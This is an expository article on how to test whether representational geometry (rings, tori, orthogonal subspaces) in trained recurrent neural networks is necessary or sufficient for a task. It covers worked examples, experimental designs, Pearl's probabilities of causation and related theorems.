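# Testing whether representational geometry is necessary or sufficient for a task in trained recurrent networks

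## Recurrent networks and the geometry of their activity

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network whose units feed back on one another, so its activity depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one. Engineers use RNNs for speech, text and other sequences. Neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks to generate hypotheses about how brain circuits might solve the same tasks. After training, the joint activity of the units often traces out a recognizable shape, such as a ring, a curved surface or a pair of planes at right angles, which is called the network's representational geometry. Researchers test whether this geometry is necessary for a task by blocking it and checking whether the network can still perform the task. They test whether it is sufficient by imposing it and checking whether the network then performs the task.

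### The equation and how the network learns

Most of this research uses a "rate" network, in which each unit has a continuous level of activity in place of the separate spikes of a biological neuron. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the standard form:

dx/dt = −x + W r + J_in u, with r = φ(x) and y = J_out r

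The vector x holds one number for each of the N units. The function φ, here tanh, acts on each number separately and maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The result, r, is the vector of "firing rates". W is the N-by-N table of recurrent weights, whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The input at time t is u, which J_in distributes over the units. The readout, J_out, turns the firing rates into the output y. The term −x is a leak, so activity would decay to zero without input or recurrence.

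A computer solves the equation in small time steps. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024) uses a version in which each new state is α times the old state plus 1 − α times the new recurrent and external input. With α = 0.8 and a delay of 45 steps, the leak alone preserves only 0.8^45, or about 0.00004, of a starting value. The units therefore have to keep driving one another through W to hold a memory across the delay.

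Training starts from random weights. The network runs through a batch of trials, and the task loss is the squared difference between the output and the target output, averaged over time and trials. To find how much each weight contributed to the error, the training program treats the recurrent network as a deep feedforward network, with one copy of all the units for each time step and the same weights between successive copies. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) calls this "unfolding". The program then applies the chain rule backwards from the last copy to the first, adds up each weight's contributions over all the steps, and changes W, J_in and J_out slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this procedure, called backpropagation through time, thousands of times.

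The task loss depends on the network only through its output y, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, however different their internal activity. Any geometry that appears results from the task, the architecture, the initial weights and the biases of gradient descent, rather than from an explicit term in the loss.

### State space: two angles held through a delay

State space has one axis per unit. The activity of a 100-unit network at one moment is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and its activity over a trial is a path through that space.

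Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, trained a 100-unit network to remember the orientations of two lines. The first line appears briefly, followed by a delay of variable length, the second line, and another delay. After a "go" signal, the network must report both orientations. The target outputs are the cosine and sine of twice each angle, because lines at 0 and 180 degrees are the same.

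If we plot the state of Cueva and colleagues' network at the end of the first delay, with one point per trial and a different first line on each trial, the points form a ring. Similar orientations are next to each other, and two directions of state space account for 92% of the variance. After the second line, the state has to encode both angles. The points then cover a surface with one loop for each angle, and it takes four directions to account for 93% of the variance.

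### Distance, angle, dimension, curvature and topology

The simplest geometric feature is the distance between two states, which is the square root of the summed squared differences over all units. A table of the distances between all pairs of conditions describes the shape without reference to any particular unit, which is why *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) treats it as a useful intermediate level of description. Rotating the whole cloud of points changes the units' activity but not the distances. Many analyses instead use the representational similarity matrix, a table of inner products. The distances can be computed from this table, since the squared distance between states a and b is a·a + b·b − 2a·b.

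When different pieces of information occupy different subspaces, the angles between those subspaces affect whether changing one piece disturbs another. The first principal angle between two planes in state space is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the angle between the directions perpendicular to that first pair within their respective planes. If both angles are 90 degrees, the planes are orthogonal, and movement within one doesn't change the position along the other. Cueva and colleagues held the first orientation fixed while varying the second, which traces a loop in one plane, and then did the reverse. The angles between the leading directions of the two planes clustered around 90 degrees. This arrangement looks well suited to keeping one memory from disturbing the other, and Cueva and colleagues argue that the task requires it.

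Effective dimension is the number of directions that carry most of the variance. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. With variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 10 and its square is 100. The squares sum to 16 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 34, so the participation ratio is 100/34, or about 2.9. Activity varies along four directions, but the two weaker ones together add less than one to the ratio. If D variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses this case to motivate the measure. The ratio never exceeds the number of directions with nonzero variance, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*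 (2025) accordingly describes it as a softer version of matrix rank. In the two-angle network, the ratio was near 2 after the first line and near 4 after the second.

These numbers give the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains a shape, which can be higher than the dimension of the shape itself. A ring, for example, is one-dimensional because a single angle locates any point on it, but it lies in a two-dimensional plane. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) draws this distinction for neural recordings generally, noting that principal component analysis finds the flat embedding space, while nonlinear methods can find the curved surface inside it.

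The topology of a shape consists of the properties that survive bending and stretching, as long as nothing tears and no separate parts fuse. A circle and an ellipse, for example, have the same topology. A torus, such as the surface of a donut, combines two independent loops. On a donut the two loops are not equivalent. A circuit around the central hole is longer along the outer rim than along the inner one, so the same change in the angle around the hole covers a different distance depending on the other angle. A Clifford torus has the same topology but avoids this unevenness by placing the two circles in orthogonal planes, which requires four dimensions.

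Cueva and colleagues first saw what looked like a donut in a three-dimensional projection. Over time, however, the surface seemed to pass through itself, and the two angles swapped places on it. A real crossing is impossible while the input is constant, because the equation gives each state exactly one future, so the apparent crossing had to be an artifact of projecting a four-dimensional object into three dimensions. The angle measurements then favored the Clifford torus, a conclusion no purely topological method could have reached.

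Gaussian curvature, the usual measure of a surface's curvature, is zero if small pieces of the surface can be laid flat without stretching, positive on a sphere and negative on a saddle. A donut has positive curvature on the outside and negative curvature around the hole, while a Clifford torus is flat everywhere. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained networks on a similar task with two angles and found a torus with regions of positive and negative curvature. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Cueva and colleagues concluded only that their surface resembled a Clifford torus more than a donut, and they did not measure its curvature. Two loops in exactly orthogonal planes give a flat surface whatever the shape of each loop, so nonzero curvature means either that the planes are not quite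 orthogonal or that the loop for one angle changes with the value of the other.

### The readout and its null space

The output depends on the firing rates only through J_out. With 100 units and four outputs, J_out has four rows, so at least 96 independent directions v satisfy J_out v = 0. These directions span the readout null space. Adding activity along any of them does not change the output at that moment.

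Activity in the null space may still change the output a moment later. Such activity v enters the equation through the recurrent term as W v, which may not lie in the null space. For example, suppose a network has two linear units, where the first excites the second with weight 1 and the readout consists of the second unit alone. Activity in the first unit is then entirely in the null space. If that activity jumps by 1 at time zero, it decays as e^(−t), while the second unit, and therefore the output, follows t·e^(−t). The output starts at zero, rises to about 0.37 after one time constant, and then fades.

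In the model of reaching movements in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021), activity that has no immediate effect on the output can still determine later output. The model's 200 units drive two joint torques through a readout chosen so that the state just before each of eight movements lies in its null space. These states produce no torque when they occur, but they determine the whole movement that follows. Kao and colleagues call such activity immediately null but prospectively potent. Other disturbances of the starting state had no effect on the torques even later, either because their consequences cancelled in the readout or because the recurrent dynamics made them die out. For the two torques, the prospectively potent part of state space had an effective dimension of about 8. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that removing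 activity from the null space at one moment is harmless, or that structure found there has no function.

The size of an activity pattern also does not show how much it contributes to the output. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to produce a rotating signal, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. In a network that began with small readout weights, the two largest principal components were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). In a network with large readout weights, the same reconstruction failed (R² = 0.005), and a good fit required eight components. The second network's two largest components turned in the same direction under both cues, while its output turned in opposite directions. A plot of these two components would show a clear,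 regular shape but would be nearly useless for predicting the output.

### Used, incidental or inherited

A shape found in a trained network may be part of how the network performs the task, or a by-product that reliably accompanies the computation but isn't needed for it. It may also come from the inputs. Two periodic angles form a torus before any network receives them, and Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that the topology of a network's states closely follows that of its inputs. A torus in the two-angle task is therefore weak evidence about what the network learned, though the torus's angles and curvature may be better evidence.

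A shape that develops during training is not just a feature of the untrained network, but it could still be a by-product. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes RNNs that learned to remember a location on a track. As they learned, their two leading components developed a loop that mapped onto positions along the track, and similar structure appeared across random seeds and training settings. The paper calls these analyses correlative.

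The most common next step is to fit a regression or classifier that decodes a task variable from the network's states, and to take high accuracy as a sign that the network represents the variable. High accuracy shows that the information is available to the person fitting the decoder. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) cites earlier findings that decoders can recover substantial information about language even from recurrent networks with random, untrained weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a system merely represents from information that its later stages use, and gives an example from human vision. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorize the object.

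Decoding can also fail to show which activity affects a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which are non-recurrent networks that process an image as a set of patches, on a counting task. In middle layers, replacing the activity of patches that showed objects with activity from another image flipped the answer, although decoders recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from these patches, but the same replacement no longer affected the answer.

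Comparing geometries between networks also does not reliably show whether they compute the same function. A feedforward network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity computes W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, preserves the output for every input but can change the geometry of the hidden activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, used such output-preserving changes to arrange the hidden states of a working network in the outline of an elephant. They did much the same with a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, without changing its predicted labels on the training set. In their linear simulations, linear predictivity, a popular score for how well one network's activity predicts another's, depended mainly on which kind of solution each network used, and much less on whether the two computed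 the same function. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found nonlinear networks that compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, and others that compute different functions with highly correlated ones.

The basic argument for those feedforward networks also applies to a recurrent network in which φ leaves its input unchanged. Replacing x with Qx, W with QWQ⁻¹, J_in with QJ_in and J_out with J_outQ⁻¹ leaves every output identical at every moment. If Q stretches one axis of a circular ring tenfold, the ring becomes a thin ellipse and its participation ratio falls from 2 to about 1.02. Distances, angles and curvature change too, and only the topology and the number of occupied directions stay the same. With a nonlinear φ such as tanh, most choices of Q do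 not preserve the output exactly, so the equation alone does not show how much a trained nonlinear network's geometry can change without affecting its output.

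## What necessity and sufficiency mean for a geometric feature

Cueva and colleagues argue that the two-angle memory task requires orthogonal planes, which is a claim of necessity. To test it, an experimenter has to specify what counts as performing the task, which networks to consider and how much training they get. The experimenter also has to define orthogonality as a range, such as "both principal angles exceed 80 degrees". Two planes always lie at some angle to each other, so the angle can't be deleted the way a unit can. Blocking orthogonality therefore means forcing the planes to some other angle, and the result may depend on which one.

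### Stating the two claims

Let F be the feature, C the class of networks, and ε the highest task loss that still counts as success. C is defined by the architecture, the number of units, the function φ, the amount of noise, and whether the readout can adapt. F is strictly necessary if every network in C with a loss of at most ε has F.

This definition covers every possible network, including those no training procedure would find. Experiments usually test a narrower claim, that no network trained within a certain budget reaches ε without F. The budget includes the number of training steps, the optimizer, the initial weights and the effort spent on tuning.

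A feature can also help without being necessary. Networks that have it may learn faster or tolerate more noise, while networks without it still reach ε. Whether a feature is necessary can also depend on the choice of threshold. If networks without F can reach a loss of 0.02 but no lower, then F is necessary for ε = 0.01 but not for ε = 0.05.

"Sufficient" has two readings. The universal reading is that every network in C that has F succeeds at the task. This is nearly always false for a geometric feature, because the readout is not part of the internal geometry. The equation for x doesn't contain J_out, so setting J_out to zero leaves the internal activity unchanged but makes the output zero on every trial.

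On the rescue reading, a failing network would succeed if it acquired F and nothing else changed. Whether this holds depends on what the network already has. Grace Lindsay makes the same point about brains in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*. Neuroscientists may describe a brainstem structure as sufficient for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs vocal cords and lungs. Many conditions are jointly sufficient for the cries, but none is sufficient alone.

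### Two values stored at an angle

A small example shows how much these qualifications matter. Suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, in the state

x = a·u + b·v + noise

where u and v are unit vectors at an angle θ, and the noise has variance s² in every direction. A linear readout w estimates a by computing w·x. For the estimate to be unbiased whatever the values of a and b, w must satisfy w·u = 1 and w·v = 0. If we choose axes so that u = (1, 0) and v = (cos θ, sin θ), the solution with the least noise is w = (1, −cos θ/sin θ). The error variance is s² times the squared length of w:

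s²(1 + cos²θ/sin²θ) = s²/sin²θ

This equals s² at 90 degrees, 1.33s² at 60, 4s² at 30 and about 33s² at 10.

Without noise, orthogonality is unnecessary. The error is zero at every angle except 0 and 180 degrees, where u and v lie on the same line and no readout can separate a from b. With noise, orthogonality helps, but most of the benefit comes well before 90 degrees. Widening the angle from 10 to 30 degrees removes 88% of the error variance, while widening it from 60 to 90 degrees removes only 25%.

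Now suppose the readout is fixed along u. Its output is a + b cos θ + noise. The noise contributes s² at every angle, but the b cos θ term also adds error to the estimate of a. At 30 degrees this term is 87% of b, and within this range it is zero only at 90 degrees.

Suppose that in both cases a and b are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, that s² is 0.01, and that success means a mean squared error of at most 0.05. The unbiased adaptable readout then needs 0.01/sin²θ ≤ 0.05, which means an angle of at least about 27 degrees. An adaptable readout with a little bias needs only about 25 degrees. The fixed readout needs cos²θ + 0.01 ≤ 0.05, which means at least about 78 degrees. So near-orthogonality is necessary for one class of networks and unnecessary for the other, although the task, the noise and the threshold are the same. At a threshold of 0.01, the fixed readout and the unbiased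 adaptable readout both need exactly 90 degrees.

The fixed readout also separates the two readings of sufficiency, because orthogonality can rescue one failing network without guaranteeing success in general. A network with its readout along u and an angle of 30 degrees between u and v fails, and rotating v to 90 degrees from u rescues it. But if the readout points along v, the network outputs b instead of a, even when u and v are orthogonal.

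In a recurrent network, W also acts on the state. If we constrain the geometry during training, both W and J_out can adapt to it, as the adaptable readout does. Rotating the activity of a finished network without changing its weights is closer to the fixed readout, so we should expect finished networks to appear more dependent on their geometry than the task is.

### Necessary for the task or for one network

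Much of the current vocabulary comes from research on networks that have already been trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analyzing how AI models work internally, defines a component as necessary for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior disappear, and sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses more cautious wording. Patching means copying activity from a run on one input into a run on another. If patching corrupted activity into a component spoils a good run, the component is "necessary to maintain" the behavior. If patching good activity into it repairs a corrupted run, the component is "sufficient to restore" the behavior.

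Tests of necessity and sufficiency can identify different components of the same circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace". Corrupting activity shows that three components are necessary: the representations of the two words, an attention head that moves information between words, and a neuron in the next layer. Restoring the neuron alone repairs the behavior, because the other two components act through it. Redundant components can each be sufficient without being necessary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares this to an OR gate, where either input alone turns on the output. In an AND gate, both inputs are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

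All of these results concern one set of trained weights. Even if one network needs a geometry to maintain its performance, the task may not require that geometry, since another network might have learned to perform the task without it.

### One success and many failures

Strict necessity is a universal claim, so a single network in C that reaches ε without F refutes it, however rare such networks are or however unusual the training was. But no number of successful networks with F can establish that F is necessary. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks, ten at each of four scales of initial weights, to add up whichever of two input streams a cue selected. All 40 learned the same kind of solution, but networks penalized during training for resembling that solution learned the task in a different way.

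A counterexample must lack the feature, and a low score on a measure of the feature may not establish that it does. Qian and Pehlevan point out that several common similarity scores can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a network keeps a version of the original solution in one subspace, if activity unrelated to the task fills the remaining dimensions.

Failure to train a network without F is much weaker evidence, because such a network may exist even if gradient descent didn't find it. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) gives an example from feedforward networks that recognize speech sounds. A network with one nonlinear hidden layer, trained on the original labels, had an error rate of 23.1%, while a network with three hidden layers and about the same number of parameters had 21.9%. Depth therefore looked necessary for the lower error rate.

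Ba and Caruana then trained a shallow network of about the same size to copy the outputs of a group of nine convolutional networks, and its error rate fell to 21.6%. This network had an extra linear layer to speed up learning, but that layer can be merged into the next one without changing what the network computes. A shallow network could therefore reach the lower error rate, but direct training had not found the right weights.

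Recurrent networks can also look less capable than they are. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) trained a plain four-layer RNN to reproduce sequences of numbers. It reached 14% accuracy, even after they tried five learning rates. They then added a term to the loss that pulled the RNN's internal representations toward those of a transformer with random weights. Accuracy rose to 43%, although the transformer itself scored only about 1% and so had no solution for the RNN to copy.

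Subramaniam and colleagues also used this method on a 50-layer feedforward network that normally overfits when it learns to classify images. When they removed the extra term after 150 steps, the network still avoided overfitting, which suggests that better initial weights exist. They did not train their networks to convergence, so longer training might raise any of these scores. Still, the results are a good reason to count the initial weights as part of the training budget, and to distrust a claim of necessity based on a single training recipe.

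If a network with F blocked fails to learn the task, an experimenter can make that failure more informative by training for longer, trying other optimizers and starting from the weights of a working network. Ba and Caruana's method suggests a harder test, in which the blocked network learns to copy the outputs of a successful one. If it fails at that too, the case for necessity is stronger, but only a mathematical argument can show that no network in C can do the task without F.

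The universal reading of sufficiency is just as easy to refute, since one network that has F but fails the task is enough. If imposing F restores a network's performance, the rescue claim holds for that network, but a failed rescue is ambiguous because the procedure that imposed F may have damaged something else.

### The arms of a full design

A full test compares five groups of networks, or arms.

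| Arm | What training minimizes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Task loss | Does F appear without encouragement, and how good is ordinary performance? |
| Feature blocked | Task loss plus a penalty on F | Can networks succeed without F? |
| Feature imposed with the task loss | Task loss plus a penalty on departures from F | Does F make learning faster or better? |
| Feature imposed without the task loss | Only the penalty on departures from F | Does performance follow from F alone? |
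| Sham constraint | Task loss plus an equally strong penalty on something else | How much harm does any constraint of this strength do? |

The networks in every arm should have the same architecture, initial weights and training trials. The experimenter also has to measure F in every arm, because a penalty may not change F as intended.

If the blocked networks fail and the sham networks succeed, this is evidence that F is necessary within this class and budget. If both fail to the same degree, the constraint itself may be the problem. If F speeds up learning when training includes the task loss, but networks with F alone fail, then F is helpful but not sufficient. Training for Subramaniam and colleagues' guided RNN imposed a feature alongside the task loss. The network's gain in accuracy shows that the imposed representations helped it learn, but the transformer's own score of 1% suggests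 that they would not have produced correct outputs without the task loss.

Imposing F without the task loss leaves the readout J_out untrained, so the network's outputs are arbitrary whatever its geometry. An experimenter can freeze the recurrent weights and then fit J_out to the task, but this fitting helps the network perform the task. As with any fitted decoder, a good result then shows only that the required information is available in a network that has F.

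The blocking and imposing arms also have to target the same feature. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, discuss a similar problem with groups of neurons. Activating a group may evoke a behavior and inhibiting it may suppress the behavior, even though different neurons in the group account for the two results. With geometry, an experimenter might block one angle but impose a complete table of distances between states. The table determines the angle and much else, so success in the imposing arm may have little to do with the angle.

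### Pearl's probabilities

Blocking F may ruin some training runs and leave others unharmed, so a yes-or-no verdict loses information. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed three probabilities for such cases in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define them for any cause and effect. For a feature F and success on a task, they become:

PN = P(would fail without F | has F and succeeds)

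PS = P(would succeed with F | lacks F and fails)

PNS = P(would succeed with F and would fail without it)

In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl writes that the probability of sufficiency (PS) measures the presence of a process that can produce the effect, while the probability of necessity (PN) emphasizes the absence of other processes that could sustain the effect without the cause. A backup solution in the network would therefore lower PN without changing PS.

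Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, illustrates the probability of sufficiency (PS) with a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match. The two are equally necessary, but their PS differs. A room with no fire and no lit match almost certainly contains oxygen, so striking a match would almost certainly start a fire, and the match has a PS close to 1. Oxygen has a PS close to 0, because a room without oxygen is unlikely to contain someone striking a match. Similarly, imposing a geometric feature on networks that already have everything else the task requires gives a high PS, while imposing it on random networks, which lack almost everything else, gives a low one.

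PS can also differ sharply from the average effect of an intervention. Pearl imagines rooms in which a coin toss decides whether oxygen is present, and someone strikes a match exactly when it is. If an experimenter instead lights a match in every room, half the rooms burn. But PS is 0, because every room that originally had no fire also had no oxygen, so a match would have done nothing there. Similarly, if the networks that already have F are also the only ones with a suitable readout, imposing F on every network could give a respectable success rate without making any failing network succeed.

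Success rates alone usually give only a range for these probabilities. Suppose an experimenter assigns training runs at random, and 90% succeed with F imposed while 30% succeed with F blocked. Tian and Pearl's formulas then put PNS between 0.6 and 0.7, PN between 0.67 and 0.78, and PS between 0.86 and 1. The ranges arise because F might harm some runs. The same two success rates would result if 60% of runs need F, 30% succeed either way and 10% fail either way, or if 70% need F, 20% succeed either way and 10% succeed only without it. If F never turns a success into a failure (an assumption called monotonicity), the lower end of each range is the exact value. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges using partial knowledge of the causal structure.

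Network experiments can often avoid this problem. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure, but an experimenter can train a network twice from the same initial weights on the same trials, once with F imposed and once with F blocked. If the computation is otherwise deterministic, the fraction of pairs in which the network succeeds only with F directly estimates PNS. This estimate applies only to the method used to impose and block F. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that a claim that a cause was necessary in a specific case needs a model of what stays fixed when the cause is absent. For example, a penalty that pushes two planes to 60 degrees and one that pushes them to 10 degrees both remove orthogonality, but they may give very different values of PN.

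### Objections to "necessary and sufficient"

Biologists have argued for years about the phrase "necessary and sufficient", and in 2018 Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara proposed that they abandon it. In logic, the phrase implies that two conditions are equivalent. For example, a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles. Experiments on genes and neurons don't establish such an equivalence. The Yoshiharas preferred the terms "indispensable" and "inducing".

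Anderson and Sternberg reply that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments. A gene is "necessary" for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process, and "sufficient" if activating it makes the process happen in excess, or where or when it normally would not. Neither result defines the gene or rules out other causes. This defense seems fair for specialists who know the convention. The shorthand is riskier for geometry, where "necessary" could mean that no possible network can do the task without the feature, that no network in a particular experiment learned the task without it, or that one trained network stopped working when the feature was removed.

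The Yoshiharas also argued that a necessary part may play only a trivial role. Destroying the neurons that control an animal's legs, for instance, could reduce its aggression just by making it less energetic. Anderson and Sternberg answered by distinguishing permissive from instructive causes. Gasoline is a permissive cause of a car's motion because the car needs it but doesn't go faster with a full tank than with half a tank, while pressing the accelerator is an instructive cause because it changes the speed. An experimenter can look for the same difference by varying a geometric feature gradually. In the two-value example with an adaptable readout, changing the angle matters a great deal when the angle is small and hardly at all when it is near 90 degrees, so comparing 60 with 90 degrees could miss an effect that would be obvious when comparing 10 with 30.

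Both sides agree that a negative result is hard to interpret, because removing a part may have no effect if another part takes over. Anderson and Sternberg note that quickly inhibiting a brain structure sometimes changes behavior when permanent damage to the same structure does not, probably because the animal has time to compensate. A network can likewise compensate when a feature is blocked throughout training, but not when the feature is suddenly blocked after training. If performance survives blocking during training but not sudden blocking afterward, the likely explanation is that the finished network used the feature but the task can be done without it.

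*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes such a case in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that it is not necessary for retrieving memories, and researchers who relied on them alone might never have discovered that activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. The paper concludes that such studies show only that a region is dispensable under defined conditions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI models, where redundant pathways can make a feature dispensable even though the model uses it. The survey also describes the reverse error, in which an intervention changed a model's answer through a previously inactive route, so its success did not reveal how the model normally worked.

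Gomez-Marin argues in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* that when neuroscientists call a circuit sufficient for a behavior, they have shown only that activating the circuit was enough for them to elicit the behavior in an animal and a setting that supplied everything else. Claims of necessity depend just as much on the circumstances. Most claims of both kinds also rest on averages over many trials and individuals, and may not hold for each one.

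Artificial networks avoid part of this difficulty because an experimenter knows every weight, input and training step, and can state the conditions of a result completely or change them one at a time. Paired runs also show which individual networks depend on the feature. But Gomez-Marin's other complaint, that intervening on a system is different from explaining it, still applies. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The computers that can't display video all have damage to the video card, so she correctly infers that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture. Likewise, an experimenter who finds that a network fails without orthogonal planes still has to work out how its weights keep the planes orthogonal and how later computation uses them.

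## What theory says a task requires

A proof can show that every network in a class needs a geometric feature, provided its assumptions hold, whereas a failed training run cannot. For recurrent networks, existing proofs establish what information the state must carry and, for some tasks, its topology and minimum dimension. They place fewer constraints on angles and distances, whose best values depend on the noise.

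### Many decisions from one estimate

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, consider a network that makes many yes-or-no decisions about the same hidden quantities, such as the amounts of food and water on offer. These quantities form a point h with D coordinates. At each time step, the network receives h plus fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, passed through a fixed transformation that may be nonlinear but maps different points to different inputs. In task i, the network decides whether c_i·h > b_i, where c_i is a unit vector, so a flat boundary separates the two answers. For every task, an optimal network outputs the exact probability that the answer is yes, given the observations so far.

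According to the theorem, the state of an optimal network must contain the best available estimate of h if the vectors c_i span all D dimensions, which takes at least D tasks. None of the tasks requires the network to output that estimate. The proof resembles locating a phone from its distances to several cell towers.

After t observations, the best estimate is their mean, μ. If nothing else is known about h, the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√t in every direction. The probability of a yes is then Φ(k_i√t/σ), where k_i is the signed distance from μ to the boundary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because Φ always increases, the probability determines the distance:

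k_i = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(y_i)

The distance also equals c_i·μ − b_i, so D independent boundaries give D independent linear equations, which determine the D coordinates of μ. The network computes its outputs from its state, so the state also determines μ. Transforming the input doesn't change this, because the transformation loses no information.

For example, with σ = 0.2 and 20 observations, σ/√t is about 0.045. If the network outputs a 98% probability that h₁ is above zero, its implied estimate of h₁ is 2.05 × 0.045, or about 0.09. If it outputs 50% for h₂, the implied estimate is zero. Without noise the argument fails, because every optimal output is 0 or 1 no matter how far the point is past the boundary.

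Vafidis and colleagues call a representation disentangled if it encodes each variable along its own, approximately orthogonal direction. They get from "the state determines μ" to this geometry in two steps. First, the network's output function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve very close to Φ, so μ is approximately a linear function of the values that enter the sigmoid. Second, the decoding directions for the coordinates of μ have inner products proportional to (CᵀC)⁻¹, where C is the matrix with rows c_i. With many random boundaries, this matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, and the directions become orthogonal. With few boundaries, they may not be orthogonal. For example, if D is 2 and there are two boundaries, one with its vector along the h₁ axis and the other's 60 degrees away, the decoding directions are about 117 degrees apart.

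This last step concerns the values that enter the sigmoid, one per task, which the readout computes from the firing rates r as J_out r. The theorem therefore implies that μ is approximately linearly decodable from r, but it leaves a gap that matters for recurrent networks. It doesn't fix the angles within r, since the proof does not rule out output-preserving changes of the kind described earlier, which can alter those angles.

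Vafidis and colleagues trained 64-unit RNNs on two hidden variables, then froze each network and fitted a linear decoder for h using three quadrants of the plane. On the held-out fourth quadrant, the median R² over five networks was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the fit included every quadrant. Decoding generalized poorly when there were fewer tasks than hidden variables, as the theorem would suggest. In the RNNs, the angle between the decoding directions approached 90 degrees only when tasks greatly outnumbered variables. In transformers, it was already near 90 degrees once the number of tasks reached the number of variables, so the tasks alone do not determine the angle.

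The trained RNNs stored their estimate on a two-dimensional sheet of stable states. RNNs trained without input noise did not develop this sheet. Adding more noise during training improved generalization to the unseen quadrant, even though it lowered classification accuracy to the low 90s. With enough noise, networks trained on three tasks could match networks trained on twelve.

### Optimal networks and merely good ones

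The theorem assumes exact probabilities, which no trained network produces. Vafidis and colleagues extend it to imperfect networks whose output errors average zero and are independent across tasks. The error in the implied estimate then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks. Independence is doubtful because all the outputs come from the same state, so an error in that state can affect many of them at once.

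High accuracy is also a much weaker requirement than optimality. A network that rounded every probability to 0 or 1 would classify just as accurately, but no distances could be recovered from its outputs. The cross-entropy loss used in training penalizes rounding, because a confident wrong answer produces a very large loss. Far from a boundary, however, it barely penalizes errors in the implied distance. At a distance of 0.4 in the example above, the optimal probability differs from 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁸. Outputting 0.999 instead increases the cross-entropy by only 0.001, but implies a distance of 0.14.

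For a good network, precision therefore matters much only for nearby boundaries. More tasks put more boundaries near each point, and more noise widens the region in which probabilities are informative, which may be why both helped in the simulations. When Vafidis and colleagues trained RNNs to report their confidence at any moment, the best decoding came close to the theoretical limit for an optimal estimator. Those networks were nearly optimal, so the theorem plausibly explains what they learned. However, it proves necessity only at the lowest achievable loss, and a looser success threshold would need a different proof.

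### Topology comes largely from the inputs

Pellegrino and Chadwick's theorem assumes nothing about how well the network performs the task. Suppose m numbers κ specify the whole input on a trial, as two angles do in a memory task. The proof combines the network's state x with the time t and these numbers to form y = (x, t, κ). Within a trial, κ stays constant and t advances at a steady rate, so y obeys an equation with no outside input. Each starting point has exactly one solution, and nearby starting points have nearby solutions. The set of all y therefore has the same topology as the (m + 1)-dimensional space formed by combining the set of inputs with a time axis.

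Discarding t and κ recovers x. This projection can merge points but can't add dimensions, so the activity over all trials and times has at most m + 1 dimensions, regardless of the recurrent weights. The theorem sets no useful limit for navigation, because specifying a path that can turn at any moment takes infinitely many numbers.

A network's activity can keep the topology of a ring even when the network cannot reliably remember an angle. Suppose a network with no recurrent connections receives an angle as a point on a circle, and the input then stops. Activity decays as e^(−t), so after ten time constants the ring has about 0.005% of its original radius. It is still a ring because no two angles have merged, but very slight noise would destroy the memory.

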